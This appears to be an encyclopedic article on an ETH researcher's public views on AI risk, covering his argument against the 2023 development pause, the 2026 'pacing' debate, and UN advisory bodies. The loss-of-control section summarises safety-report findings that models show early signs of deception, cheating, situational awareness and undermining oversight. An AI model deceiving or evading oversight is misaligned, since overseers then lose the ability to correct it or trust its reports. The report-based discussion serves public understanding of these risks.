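Krause has made no known public comment on the International AI Safety Report in English or German. His fullest published remarks on AI risk come from an interview in spring 2023, about a year before the interim report.

He has since joined several discussions of related subjects at AI House Davos, a venue for debates about AI during the World Economic Forum. In January 2024 he took part in a roundtable on safety audits and standards, according to LatticeFlow (2024), and the programme of AI House Davos (2024) lists him at a breakfast on the UN's work on AI governance. Two years later he moderated a roundtable on trust in AI, with speakers including Bengio, according to LatticeFlow AI's *AI House Davos 2026* (2026). The 2026 report came out two weeks later.

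Krause also sat on a 2026 panel about global AI safety, which RegHorizon's managing partner moderated. According to RegHorizon (2026), the panellists discussed certification schemes, audits and technical benchmarks. A second RegHorizon summary reports that they agreed no single measure can contain AI's growing influence on decisions. The published accounts of these events do not attribute any particular statement to Krause.

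### The 2023 letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 1,000 AI experts, technologists and business leaders signed it, according to Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Is halting AI development the right aim for Europe's AI policy?*. Bengio signed the letter, and Krause publicly argued against the pause before Bengio appointed him as an adviser the following year.

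Krause made that argument in ETH News' *A development freeze would jeopardise transparency*, a joint interview with Alexander Ilic, executive director of the ETH AI Center. He doubted that anyone could enforce a freeze, because of the "huge commercial and strategic interests" behind the work. He also thought it would be hard to specify what to restrict without distorting competition and endangering innovation in the uses of AI.

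Krause said that even if a moratorium were declared, nobody could stop developers from continuing in secret. Work that had been largely open would then become closed, and outsiders would find it virtually impossible to learn what data had gone into a model or what biases and flaws that data had. He saw signs that this was already happening.

Krause wanted fundamental research into a safer and more trustworthy generation of AI, and interdisciplinary work on uses that benefit people. He thought AI could be useful in healthcare, for instance, only if it was reliable. He called misinformation "a real risk" because new models could generate increasingly realistic text and images, although researchers were working on ways to recognise them. He expected AI to change working life permanently, and said people find it easier to imagine the jobs that will disappear than the ones that will emerge.

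The interviewer asked Ilic about the letter's proposal for an independent review body, and Krause did not comment on it in the interview. Ilic thought testing and certification were important, particularly for specific applications, but he did not want researchers to spend all their time auditing existing models. He wanted them to train new language models openly and build open data sets for different cultures and languages, which he thought commercial providers would neglect. ETH and its sister institute in Lausanne, EPFL, later set out to do much of this. Their Swiss AI Initiative aims to train transparent, open-source language models, according to EPFL's *Joint initiative for trustworthy AI*.

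### Would a freeze have made AI less transparent?

The signatories asked for a public and verifiable pause that included all the main developers, which was narrower than a halt to AI research. During the pause, AI companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit compliance. The signatories also wanted researchers to make existing systems more transparent and easier to interpret. If the pause had worked as intended, outsiders would probably have learned more about advanced models.

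Krause worried about what would happen if a pause failed. A developer that had promised to stop but carried on would have reason to hide its work. The signatories said the pause should be verifiable but did not explain how. Krause also objected, with good reason, that the restriction would be hard to define. The signatories gave no measure of a model's power, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 without disclosing its size or training data, so a competitor could not easily tell whether its next model would be more powerful.

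He may have overestimated how easily developers could train the largest models in secret. Training them takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which a company would struggle to hide from its suppliers and staff. But as training methods improve, developers need less hardware to reach the same level of ability, so secret training becomes easier the longer a freeze lasts.

No government imposed the freeze, and developers went on to train much more powerful models, so Krause's prediction was never directly tested. The openness he hoped to protect declined even without a freeze, though a badly enforced one could still have made things worse. By the time of the 2025 report, even outside evaluators often had little access to new models. Competition alone gives companies good reason to keep their methods private. People can download some models, but they don't necessarily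 learn what data the developer used.

The debate returned in July 2026, when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development of powerful models, and the heads of other AI companies agreed. The Science Media Center Germany asked nine researchers for their reactions, but Krause was not among them. In *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?* ("Is slower AI research needed?"), Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues (2026) favoured regulation and evaluation, and considered the risks real but hard to measure.

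These calls somewhat weaken his point about commercial interests, since some of the people with the most to gain from fast development were now asking for limits on it. A company can still ask for a rule and later try to get round it. Amodei made more detailed proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He opposes a general pause, but wants outside testing, evaluators working inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. He also suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

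Evaluators inside a company would have a fair chance of noticing a hidden training run, so this plan addresses Krause's worry about secrecy much better than the 2023 letter did. It does less to address strategic interests, because a national law would not put evaluators inside companies in rival countries. Krause's concern about competition has also come up again. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would shape the rules to their own advantage.

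### "Science fiction" and loss of control

In the 2023 interview, ETH News asked Krause whether fears that machines would take people's jobs or even replace people were exaggerated. He replied that it annoyed him when nobody distinguished between risks that need to be taken seriously, such as misinformation, and "science fiction", such as machines taking over the world. He said this made an informed discussion about the actual risks difficult.

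All three editions of the International AI Safety Report have a section on loss of control, which includes scenarios of this kind. In the interim report, Bengio noted that experts broadly agreed that existing general-purpose AI was not capable enough to pose a significant risk of it. They disagreed about future systems. Some found loss of control implausible, some found it likely, and others thought it improbable but severe enough to deserve attention. The disagreement was hard to resolve because they had no agreed method for estimating the probability.

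According to the 2025 report, humans could lose control of an AI system only if two conditions were met. The system would need abilities that could undermine human control, such as planning on its own, advanced programming or evading oversight. It would also have to use them, either because someone had instructed it to or because its training had given it goals that its developers did not intend. Bengio reported modest progress towards the necessary abilities since May 2024. Expert views still ranged from considering loss of control implausible to taking seriously the possibility that it could end in human extinction.

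A year later, in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues found early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at a level that would let a system escape control. Models had become better at planning and at undermining oversight. The experts disagreed because they had different expectations about future systems' abilities, behavior and deployment. Before the launch, Bengio told Transformer that a number of concerns "were only theoretical until this year" (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). The article mentions early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances). Models have become much more capable since then.

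Experiments now support some steps in a loss of control scenario, so the whole idea is harder to call science fiction than it was in 2023. They don't establish that a takeover is likely. Krause's complaint was partly that people mix up different kinds of risk, and someone could agree with that without dismissing loss of control. In the report, Bengio keeps loss of control separate from misinformation and states which parts are hypothetical.

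The evidence for Krause's example of a serious risk is also incomplete. In the 2025 report, Bengio wrote that general-purpose AI makes it easier to produce persuasive content on a large scale, but that there was limited evidence of how often people tried to use it to manipulate public opinion or how well those attempts worked.

Krause made the remark before he became an adviser. There is no public record of whether he still held that view in 2024.

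### What he said about trustworthy AI in 2021

In the ETH Board's 2021 interview *Trustworthy AI requires interdisciplinary collaboration*, Krause said that AI was a source of "both dreams and nightmares", partly because of novels and Hollywood films. He said that, as a researcher, he was more concerned about people blindly using or abusing current technologies, and about the consequences of unreliable or discriminatory systems. He added that fear should not guide people's response.

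His worry about blind use has something in common with the "passive" loss of control described in the 2025 report. People hand important decisions to AI systems and gradually stop supervising them, perhaps because the decisions are too fast or complex to follow, or because people trust the systems too much. This can happen even if the systems never resist human control. Krause did not make this connection himself, and he was talking about the technology of 2021.

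He also argued that people can judge whether an AI system is trustworthy only in the context of a specific application. A recommendation engine that suggests a film someone dislikes does little harm, but a mistake by a medical system or a self-driving car can be serious. The problems that arise in medicine also differ from those in law or insurance. This standard is hard to meet for general-purpose AI, because the same chatbot may recommend films and give medical advice. A developer who followed it would have to assess the chatbot separately for each important use, and could not foresee all of them.

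Krause said that learning algorithms should not behave unexpectedly. He gave the example of a car's camera system that fails to recognise a road sign because of a sticker that would hardly confuse a person. He said engineers should analyse such mistakes systematically and understand the cause of each one before they adapt the algorithm.

He did not think people must know exactly how a system reached its decision. Nobody knows exactly which brain processes lead to a human decision either, but people can still explain their decisions, and he wanted algorithms to have a similar ability. For the road sign, researchers could check whether the algorithm had relied on the background instead of the sign. Such a check seems safer than relying on a system's own explanation.

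Krause said that applying knowledge across fields and quickly solving very different kinds of complex problems was "a uniquely human ability", and that AI was very far from achieving it. This statement has dated quickly, because the general-purpose systems that the International AI Safety Report covers now do much of what he described.

### The UN advisory body

In October 2023 Krause joined the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI. ELLIS (2023), a European network of machine learning researchers whose Zurich unit he directed, announced that he would help build a global scientific consensus on the risks, challenges and opportunities of AI. In a statement to LatticeFlow on joining, he called globally coordinated governance "essential to harness AI for humanity while addressing its inherent risks and uncertainties". He said the world needed a unified and inclusive approach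 as AI expertise and computing capacity spread to more countries.

The list of United Nations appointments gives Switzerland beside his name. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists government officials, academics and executives from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among his fellow members. They also included Alondra Nelson, later a fellow senior adviser, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute who had signed its letter calling for the freeze. The body's reports are collective texts by people who disagreed on important questions, so they don't show what Krause himself thought.

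In its interim report of December 2023, the UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body (2023) said its members broadly agreed that AI suffered from a "global governance deficit" and that the UN had a role in addressing it. They noted that much of the Global South had been largely missing from discussions of the subject. They attributed some risks to technical limitations, such as bias and hallucination, and others to human misuse, such as deepfakes and hostile information campaigns. They also warned that people might trust AI systems too much.

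The members' final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), recommended an independent international scientific panel on AI, with experts from different disciplines serving in a personal capacity. They proposed three kinds of publication:

- an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, which would identify where scientists agree and where they need to do more research
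- quarterly digests of research on how AI could help to achieve the UN's Sustainable Development Goals
- additional reports when new risks or gaps in governance emerge

The annual report would have a broader subject than the International AI Safety Report, and the UN's nearly universal membership behind it.

The General Assembly established such a panel on 26 August 2025, according to ELLIS (2026), and appointed its 40 members the following February. They will publish an annual assessment of existing research, according to UNRIC's *Anna Korhonen appointed for UN panel on Artificial Intelligence*. At their first meeting, Secretary-General António Guterres told them that the advisory body's work meant they did not "start from zero", as UN News reported in *'The world is looking to you for clarity'* (2026). Krause is not a member, but Bengio is, as AFP reported in *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian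 tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* (2026), and so are Bernhard Schölkopf and Krause's ETH colleague Mennatallah El-Assady.
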